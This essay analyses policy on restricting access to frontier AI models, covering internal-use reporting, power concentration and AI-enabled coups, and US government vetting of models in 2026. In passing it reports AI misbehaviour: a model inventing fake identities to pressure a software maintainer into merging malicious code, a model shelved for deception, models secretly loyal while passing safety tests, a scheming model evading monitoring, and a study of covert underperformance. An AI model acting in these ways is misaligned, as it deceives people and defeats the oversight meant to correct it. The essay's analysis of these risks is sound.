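Knowing what share of changes experts review would help outsiders judge how far a company has automated its AI development. If that share fell from 90% in one quarter to 40% in the next, a regulator would know that the company was relying more on its models to build their successors, even without learning what the changes were.

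Developers would report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues also count a model as internal when outsiders can use it, if the developer uses it for sensitive work such as training or safety research. The usual definition covers only models that nobody outside the developer can use, so Mythos Preview would have stopped counting as internal when the first partner received it, although Anthropic's staff kept using it.

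Some disclosures could do harm. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might do the same, and a description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a scheming model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details from the public. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify developers' answers, but expect developers to have little reason to lie because a false statement would stay on record. The August report suggests a subtler problem, which is that a developer can publish a true figure without saying how close it is to a threshold. The best remedy so far is to give evaluators access to the private version, which METR had.

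### The case for keeping models inside

Defenders of restriction can answer that a model with few users has few chances to do harm. A fault that appears once in a million sessions would appear about once every 50 days if 2,000 employees each started ten sessions a day. It would appear 20 times a day if the public started 20 million sessions, often in front of people who can't recognise it. The gap narrows when employees run large teams of agents, and an internal fault may be worse because the model can change training code. But for faults that harm ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, keeping the model internal prevents harm.

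Expert testers can find some faults without a public release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills while the public had no access to the model. Government testers in Britain and America have also worked with non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the companies used the testers' jailbreaks to strengthen the safeguards. In a British test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer on GitHub into accepting malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour before release and shelved the model because of it.

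Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Users of public chatbots can't see that reasoning or how much code the models write inside the companies. A developer can also withhold a model and still disclose what it can do, as Anthropic did when it published a system card for Mythos Preview.

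There is an older argument for the opposite policy, gradual public deployment. If a developer releases each model as it is built, people meet new abilities in small steps, and failures appear while they are still minor, so the developer can correct them before the next model. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released GPT-2 in stages. The argument depends on early failures being small enough to recover from, which is a fair assumption for Fable 5's false alarms but not for help with an engineered virus.

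Faster research strengthens the argument for gradual release where failures are recoverable. If research moves twice as fast as before, a developer that keeps its models internal for six months then releases what used to be a year's progress. The public learns about the new abilities late and has to deal with more of them at once. Brief previews followed by release, as Google and OpenAI used in autumn 2026, keep the steps smaller than a long restriction does.

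Public use and expert testing also find different problems. Thousands of users are good at discovering jailbreaks, false alarms and rare errors. They would learn little about sabotage by a model inside the developer, because the public version has stronger safeguards and no permission to alter the company's code. An evaluator who can inspect internal logs is more useful for that risk than a general release. The weakness of the present arrangements is that they depend on the developers' consent. SB 53 does not require outside testing, and a company that dislikes a finding can redact the evidence or decline to invite the evaluator back.

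### Results that scientists cannot repeat

Science relies on other people repeating a result, but only a chosen few can try this with a restricted model. An independent researcher who doubts Model 2's 62.8% can't rerun the test or check whether a small change in the instructions would alter the score. Someone studying deception has to use public models, and may not know whether the findings hold for stronger models with internal permissions. Sharing confidential documents with evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues propose, helps oversight but doesn't give other scientists a model to experiment on.

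Part of this loss is a delay. Since November, researchers have been able to study the inner workings of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. But models with similar scores can behave differently, so experiments on Kimi can't explain why Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a maintainer. For a model that is never released, the loss may be permanent. GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the models that safety researchers would most like to examine, because of its deceptive behaviour, but they can do so only if OpenAI lets them.

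## Whether exclusive access concentrates power

A developer that decides who may study a withheld model also decides who may profit from it or use it against others. That could concentrate power by giving a small group a lasting economic, political or military advantage that others cannot check.

Ordinary market success is not in itself a concentration of power, because others can undo it. A company with the best product may earn a fortune, but customers can leave, competitors can catch up and courts can break the company up. Unequal access alone doesn't concentrate power either. A clinic without Mythos Preview may be easier to attack than a bank that has it, but the bank gains no control over the clinic. Both market success and unequal access can come to concentrate power if the advantage lasts and nobody can limit it.

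*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that today. No country earns more than a quarter of global income, and no company earns even 1%.

### Three routes to a lasting advantage

The most familiar route is commercial. A developer can keep its model exclusive and sell what the model produces. If the model could run a software business with one human manager, the developer could start such businesses in one market after another, and competitors that had to hire people would struggle to match its prices. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to operate, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Hadshar points out that leaders of such undertakings have to persuade their workers that the work is acceptable,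 while the owner of an AI workforce would not. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to look after its citizens, because it would no longer depend on taxing their work.

Someone could also use a model to seize political or military power directly, for example by hacking an army's systems or planning a coup better than its opponents can plan a defence.

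The third route is control over what others can know or build. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been told to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to ChatGPT-6, notes that the instruction could have distorted the answer for anyone who asked, not only Musk's critics.

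The same article says that when Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it deliberately held back the skills that most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as optimising software for AI chips. The company estimated that the new models were about as good at these tasks as an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives a safety reason, but a start-up trying to compete with it still gains less from the new models than a start-up in another field. The effect on Anthropic's lead is unclear, because its own researchers face the same limit unless they have another model in which these skills weren't held back.

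These routes can reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and people who can't find out what is happening are less able to resist it.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examined the political and military route in detail. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
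2. Advanced AI systems will be able to do those people's work.
3. A few leaders may gain control of such systems without effective checks.
4. Those leaders could then seize power with very little human help, even in an established democracy.

The paper describes three ways of gaining that control. Under singular loyalty, a head of state orders military or government AI to be trained to obey that person instead of the law. Under secret loyalty, someone at an AI developer trains a model to pass its safety tests while secretly serving that person. If the model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems the army buys years later. Under exclusive access, a small group has a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, and uses it to gather power until the group can act.

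An access restriction directly creates only exclusive access, but it could also help to hide secret loyalties. Hadshar notes that outsiders may be unable to detect such loyalties if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than everyone else's.

History mostly supports the first premise, since mature democracies almost never have coups. However, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene, so conspirators may need fewer supporters than the premise suggests. The second premise is a forecast that depends on armed forces handing over weapons and decisions to autonomous systems. Hadshar hopes they will be cautious, though rivalry between great powers could rush them. The third assumes someone can make a model reliably loyal, but a conspirator's model might prove as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

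In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% a year, but the argument implies that the risk is lower at first and rises once AI can replace soldiers and officials. The estimate is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count.

The paper recommends that developers make and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent parties. It advises governments to supervise developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one developer. Stix and colleagues proposed adding rules within each company on which employees may use its strongest internal models and for what purpose, with a board to oversee them.

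Vetted access lets a developer share a dangerous model with independent parties, which keeping the model entirely in-house does not. Once about fifty organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic was no longer the only one able to learn what the model could do. The choice of organisations limits how far this protects against concentrated power. Glasswing's eleven launch partners were ten companies and a software foundation, and their contracts allowed only security work. None was a court, a legislature or a news organisation, the kinds of institution that normally resist a seizure of power.

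### What Mythos changed

In May 2026 the forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argued that a model like Anthropic's new Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Conspirators who can disable the right networks during a constitutional crisis don't have to overpower an army. Forethought had already described a coup in which hackers shut down or took over many autonomous military systems at once. According to the post, Mythos was the first model to make this seem like a near-term threat.

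The evidence for that is limited. The plan would work only after armies had widely deployed autonomous systems, and the simulated networks that Mythos Preview defeated had nobody defending them. But if the post is right, the danger grows as the capability spreads, which is a reason to restrict access and repair networks first. The post praises Glasswing for this reason and expresses hope that other developers will copy it.

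Yet the post considers private control over access the more immediate danger. Through Glasswing, one company decided, without any agreed criteria, which infrastructure was important enough to protect and whom to trust with a tool for attacking it. The post describes Anthropic's behaviour as responsible, but favours legitimate rules over reliance on a company's good behaviour. Conspirators would also have a reason to pressure or infiltrate whichever company controlled the best model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the US government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The power to choose had therefore moved to the government but was still concentrated.

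### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

Rivals eventually match most models, so a lead becomes permanent only if its holder turns it into something that outlasts the model, such as money, control of an institution or power over competitors. The chance of that depends on how large the lead is, how long it lasts, how easily the holder can convert it into money or force, and whether rivals and institutions can respond in time.

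Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was large but not overwhelming. Epoch AI collected results from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether models can complete whole attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, so both failed most of the time. Epoch put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, but it was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5.

A lead of the same length can mean a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from every eight. On that measure, a seven-month lead is a 3.4-fold advantage, compared with 1.8-fold at the old rate.

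A thief could quickly turn such a lead into money. One of Anthropic's benchmarks uses smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every one it was tested on, though these were old flaws. A company that used its model this way would risk prosecution, but that might not deter criminals who stole the model. Turning hacking skill into force is harder, because the attacker needs a vulnerable army or a political crisis to exploit.

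A lead in hacking also shrinks as software makers fix flaws and rivals catch up, but attackers can keep what they gained in the meantime, such as stolen secrets or hidden access to a network. Seven months could therefore be enough to do lasting damage or help an existing conspiracy at the right moment, but probably not to secure lasting power without other means.

Legal commercial gains take longer. Suppose a company earns 1% of the world's income and doubles its earnings every year, while everyone else's income grows by 3%. After seven months its share would be about 1.5%. It would take almost seven years to reach half, which would give rivals and governments time to respond.

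Automated AI research could create what Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best able to extend its lead. Suppose the leader doubles its pace by automating its research, while a rival with equal resources is seven months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 14 months at the old pace, so the gap in ability has doubled. But if the rival then speeds up in the same way, it will reach each new level of ability seven months after the leader, however fast both companies improve.

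In this simplified case, automation widens the gap in capability, but the rival remains seven months behind. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those seven months to put the rival at a disadvantage. It might spend its extra income on scarce chips, persuade a government to block the rival, or use its much stronger model to seize power. Keeping the model private helps the leader by preventing rivals from copying its answers, though they can still learn from published research and departing employees.

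These conditions were only partly present in 2026. People still directed Anthropic's research, and its unreleased Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead. Rivals may also have had unreleased models. Hadshar acknowledges that the feedback between better models and faster research might die out, allowing others to catch up. More companies could also compete if progress depended less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while answering.

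### How providers have treated competitors

AI companies have already used control over access against competitors. In June 2025, Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI programming tool, reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to two Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, but the purchase was still unconfirmed (Techzine, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)*, 2025) and later fell through.

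Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity. The American Bazaar noted that three other programming tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Limited capacity may explain why Anthropic had to choose between customers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose against Windsurf.

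Anthropic had also launched its own programming tool, Claude Code, that February. This gave it a second reason to weaken Windsurf, but nobody has shown that this reason influenced the decision.

The cut-off did limited damage because Windsurf had alternatives. It quickly found other companies that hosted the older Claude models, and its customers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 through their own Anthropic accounts or switch to a rival model, such as Google's Gemini. A start-up that depended on a model with no close substitute would have suffered much more harm.

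In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used its programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid building a competing product. OpenAI confirmed the cut-off and said Anthropic could still use its models.

The same article reports a case in which a regulator intervened. Meta changed the terms for businesses using WhatsApp, which affected other companies' AI assistants. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access on the earlier terms while it decided whether the company had broken competition law. The Commission could respond because it could see the change and had the power to reverse it, at least temporarily.

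A more serious allegation, which nobody has proved, is that AI providers routinely identify critics or competitors and secretly give them worse answers. In November 2026, METR looked for deliberate underperformance on AI research tasks. It found frequent refusals on a few tasks but no meaningful cases of covert underperformance, though it warned that its methods could miss sophisticated ones. The closest confirmed case is Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which targeted a type of work rather than particular customers.

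Most of this conduct was ordinary competition, since companies often refuse to supply a rival. But it still weakens the idea that a gatekeeper will judge applicants only by safety. The Windsurf decision depended on who might own the customer, and a company could decide access to a security model the same way without saying why.

### Openness or few hands

Releasing a model widely reduces the developer's advantage, but it also gives the model to people who want to seize power. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, hospitals and opposition parties could have used it to defend themselves, and conspirators could have used it to attack them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the model with several independent organisations that can check one another. This avoids some of that danger, but it works only if at least one of the organisations is willing to oppose the developer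 or the government.

Competing developers can also check one another. If one company had a secretly loyal model, a rival's equally capable model might detect it or help defend the networks it attacked. This protection depends on rivals having similarly capable models, and policies meant to make AI safer can weaken it. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics worry a slowdown by the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. But competition may also push armies to deploy autonomous systems before they are safe.

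Defenders of restriction can also argue that monitored access leaves records. A host can log every request, but a developer has no such record when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine. Logs would help an investigator find a Glasswing partner that had searched for flaws in a competitor's product, although they might not show whether the partner later sold what it found. They are a weaker check on the host's own executives, who may be able to delete the logs or exempt themselves from logging, though storing copies with an independent body would help.

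The Stimson Center thinks that long-term restriction is the wrong priority because keeping models from bad actors takes money and attention away from repairing the systems they would attack. The Trump administration tightened control over models while proposing to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The Stimson Center would spend more on patching and on software that recognises intruders' behaviour even when the flaw they exploit is unknown. It also wants continued support for open models, which people can inspect, adapt cheaply to local needs and run privately. It does not accuse Anthropic of malice, but fears that less friendly companies could use the same safety reasons to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

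The argument about priorities is the weaker part of this case, because a government can restrict a model and fund defences at the same time. The Stimson Center does not show that restricting Mythos caused the proposed cuts, and Glasswing itself gave defenders money and free use of the model. Openness also reveals less about an AI model than about ordinary software, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers can run experiments on them, but those tests might miss a secret loyalty. The argument about control is stronger, because a gatekeeper cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A country or company that relies on such a model is therefore less exposed to political pressure.

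The case for restricting access depends on whether a dangerous capability can spread faster than people can prepare for it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that before Mythos was released, Anthropic privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. In practice, repairs were slow. Regulators can also inspect a handful of developers more easily than millions of people running their own copies of a model.

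The two sides' positions on hacking overlap, since the Stimson Center does not rule out temporary restrictions and Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start. A restriction that ends on a fixed date, or once a comparable model is freely available, gives whoever controls access less time to build a lasting advantage.

That compromise is less suitable for a model that could help someone engineer a virus, because defences against such a virus take years to build. A longer restriction is easier to justify for such a model, but it also gives the gatekeeper more time to abuse its position. The longer a restriction lasts, the more it needs outside auditors, independently held records and more than one organisation with access.

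## Governments deciding who gets access

In June 2026, the US government began taking part in decisions about who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. It forced one company to withdraw two models, asked the other to limit a launch, and then reportedly began approving lists of users. A government can hold every developer in its territory to the same rule, which no company can do. But it also commands an army and police, so its control over access can concentrate power too.

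### The June order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of AI models with advanced hacking skills (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government tests models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

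The order's 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have exclusive access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington consultancy BGR, notes that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

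The length of the delay matters because rivals keep working while defenders wait. Mythos Preview's hacking skills stayed scarce for roughly five to seven months. A 30-day delay would have taken 14 to 20% of that time from its partners, and a 90-day delay would have taken 43 to 60%. The loss is smaller if the developer is still testing the model during the delay, and the government can use that time to scan its own systems.

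The order calls the review voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

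### Two models offline

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the directive took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Project Glasswing's partners also lost Mythos 5, so for two weeks defenders could not use it to search for flaws.

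On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first.

The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 20 customers, at the government's request. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the customers. An Associated Press report, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), says the administration had approved them, which would have given officials a veto. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says only that the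 company had told the government which partners were participating.

General access resumed within weeks. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The model returned worldwide on 1 July, in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a "fragile truce". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The controls on Fable 5 had lasted 18 days, and OpenAI had waited 12 days for clearance.

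Whether the June directive was justified is hard to judge. It followed the discovery of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic received no specific details of the government's concern. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said government testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that finding applied to the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weak. But Anthropic is the source for the finding, and officials may have had information they could not publish. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to safeguard security while keeping America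 in the lead.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had requested. According to *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026), the clearinghouse uses frontier models to pool findings from government and industry, rank the worst flaws and coordinate repairs across American critical infrastructure. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and War run it with open-source groups and unnamed companies.

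Such a body could help with repairs, the slowest part of Glasswing. A shared list of flaws, with the worst first, could spare volunteer maintainers duplicate reports, though maintainers would still have to write the patches. The launch included few details about how Gold Eagle would work.

Three days later, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's account of the report, the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House said participation was "voluntary".

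The two accounts may describe different steps. Joining might be voluntary, but a developer that joins might then have to accept the government's choice of partners. Under the June order, the government and the developer choose partners together, so if CNBC's sources are right, officials went beyond the order's text. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the Associated Press account of GPT-5.6 also suggests this.

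### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House discussed the framework with technology companies the next day. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not tell the public what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

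In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

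The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner list as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, yet outsiders know little about this programme either. A company that wants to join can't look up what it has to prove.

For the same reason, outsiders can't track the autumn's models through the review. The previews of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are consistent with the order's partner stage, but also with ordinary commercial previews. OpenAI itself made the strictest known release decision of the autumn when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

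Meanwhile, the administration turned to developers' internal practices. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point pledge on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put the director of national intelligence in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In October, the task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

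According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The audits may reveal more about models that developers keep in-house, but they will examine the companies, not the government's decisions about who gets access.

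### The case for a public gatekeeper

The NSA tracks foreign hackers and knows more than any AI company about the weaknesses of American government networks, so it can better judge how dangerous a particular AI skill would be. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous skills is a more solid basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked.

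However, the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone engineer a biological virus, or one that deceives its users, could fall below the threshold. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If a new model reveals an unknown flaw, the agency has a reason to keep it secret instead of reporting it for repair.

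Supporters can also argue that governments are more accountable than AI companies. Voters can remove a government, Congress can question officials and courts can strike down unlawful orders. None of the three had any say when Anthropic chose its first fifty partners. But these checks depend on people knowing what officials have decided, and so far much of that has been secret.

The argument from competition is probably the best of the three. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival, but if every developer has to wait, none falls behind by waiting. A single reviewer also reduces the danger that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. In the earlier example of five developers, one reviewer with the same error rate as each developer would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 67% to 20%.

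A government reviewer who wrongly blocks a useful kind of model would do more harm than a company that wrongly withholds one, because a rival can offer something similar to what the company withheld, but no American company can offer what the government has blocked. A voluntary scheme also relieves only some of the competitive pressure on developers, since any of them can in principle decline to take part.

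### Whether developers can refuse

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the system as licensing in all but name. The June directive showed that the government could take a model off the market without a new law. Officials gave little warning and published no test that a developer could have passed in advance. The think tank argues that because other developers saw this happen, a request from the same officials now carries an implied threat, and to avoid that threat developers need the officials' approval before a launch.

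*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervened case by case without stating any rules.

The timing supports the critics, since OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. It was reluctant to do so. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". But OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Better evidence would come from a developer that refused a request. If it then launched without penalty, the claim that compliance is voluntary would be easier to believe.

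Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory, because the order cites no statute allowing it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That legal limit protects developers from a formal permit system but not from informal pressure. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Export controls rest on existing law, so officials can fall back on them if a company refuses.

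### Favouritism and leverage

A government can also use secret lists to favour its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee the newest models before an election and keeps them from the other, or who clears a model from a company in which his family has invested while blocking its competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but objects that the public would not find out. Secrecy would also hurt an administration that chose partners fairly, because it could not prove that it had.

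Some companies already benefit from subtler favouritism. The large companies that saw the framework in August can plan their releases around it, while a small developer of closed models has to guess what the government wants.

The charge of leverage concerns Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

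Given this history, the Center for American Progress sees little reason to trust the June directive, though it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, which seems to support the suspicion, but the difference may reflect timing, since Fable 5 was already on sale and OpenAI could still change its launch. The government also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to ruin the company. The record so far shows that officials could restrict access to punish a company, but not that they did so in June.

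### The exemption for open models

Three people familiar with the framework told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). There was a case for this in August, because open models were less capable than the best American closed ones and the administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China because of heavy rules.

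The case for the review weakened in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks. The framework can now delay an American model whose host could refuse requests and close accounts, but users who don't want to wait can download a comparable open model, which has no host and needs no review. If they do, the review moves risk to models that nobody monitors.

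Ending the exemption would only partly solve this, because the United States cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. It could review American open-weight models, where review would be most valuable because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. The exemption has probably mattered little so far, because the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the leading closed ones in early December.

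### Five standards for a gatekeeper

A restriction may be wise even if the process behind it is poor. But people who lose access can't judge whether a secret decision was wise, so they have to rely on the process. Five standards are common in other fields where officials grant or refuse permission: published criteria, reasons for each decision, a way to appeal, an expiry date and independent review.

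| Standard | June directive | Review framework and partner list |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | Partly. The order is public, but the threshold is classified and the framework was unpublished in mid-October |
| Reasons given | Only "national security" | None known for individual decisions |
| Appeal | None known | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
| Expiry | No date announced, though the controls ended after 18 days | 30 days for the government's early access, no limit for the partner stage |
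| Independent review | No. The testers belonged to the department that had imposed the controls | None in the order |

The government fully met none of the five. The 30-day limit comes closest, though it covers only one stage. The June and July restrictions were short, which limited the harm, but officials decided when they ended.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills worried the NSA most. Those risks don't explain why the public can't know how a company qualifies as a partner or how long the partner stage may last. Judges and auditors with security clearance could review classified evidence without publishing it.

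Anthropic's process in April was not much better. It explained its general aims and named its launch partners, but a company it left out could not appeal to an independent body. The move to government control therefore replaced one weak process with another. It also made rejection more serious, because a company turned down by the government may lose access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, whereas one that Anthropic rejected could still apply to OpenAI.

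The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should write the rules, because a president can undo executive measures as easily as adopt them. The Center for American Progress suggests giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A law along these lines could meet most of the five standards. Officials could still act within days in an emergency, as they did in June, but they would have to justify the action afterwards.

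### China's controls

China has had binding rules for longer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The rules and the regulator's lists of registered services are public. China therefore does better than the American framework at publishing its criteria, although companies and users there have no independent courts to turn to.

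The two systems also control different things. The American review covers how well a model can hack and who may use it first. The Chinese measures mostly cover the content a model generates for the public, and they forbid content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state. They do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so a company can build and use a powerful model internally without passing this assessment. China's controls also did not prevent people abroad from getting a model with strong hacking skills, since any of them can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

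## Who is left out, and what it costs them

Most people who depend on the world's software were never candidates for a partner list, whether Anthropic or the White House drew it up. Being left out does not always hurt them. Restricting access can create inequality in who may use a model, who benefits from its use, and who suffers if defences fail. Most complaints concern the first, which is the easiest to count, but how much exclusion hurts people depends mainly on the other two.

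### A video library and a hospital

Many products use FFmpeg, a free program for encoding and decoding video. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported the flaw, and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it. Anyone who installs the new version gets the same protection against this flaw as a Glasswing partner, although hardly any of these users are allowed to use the model.

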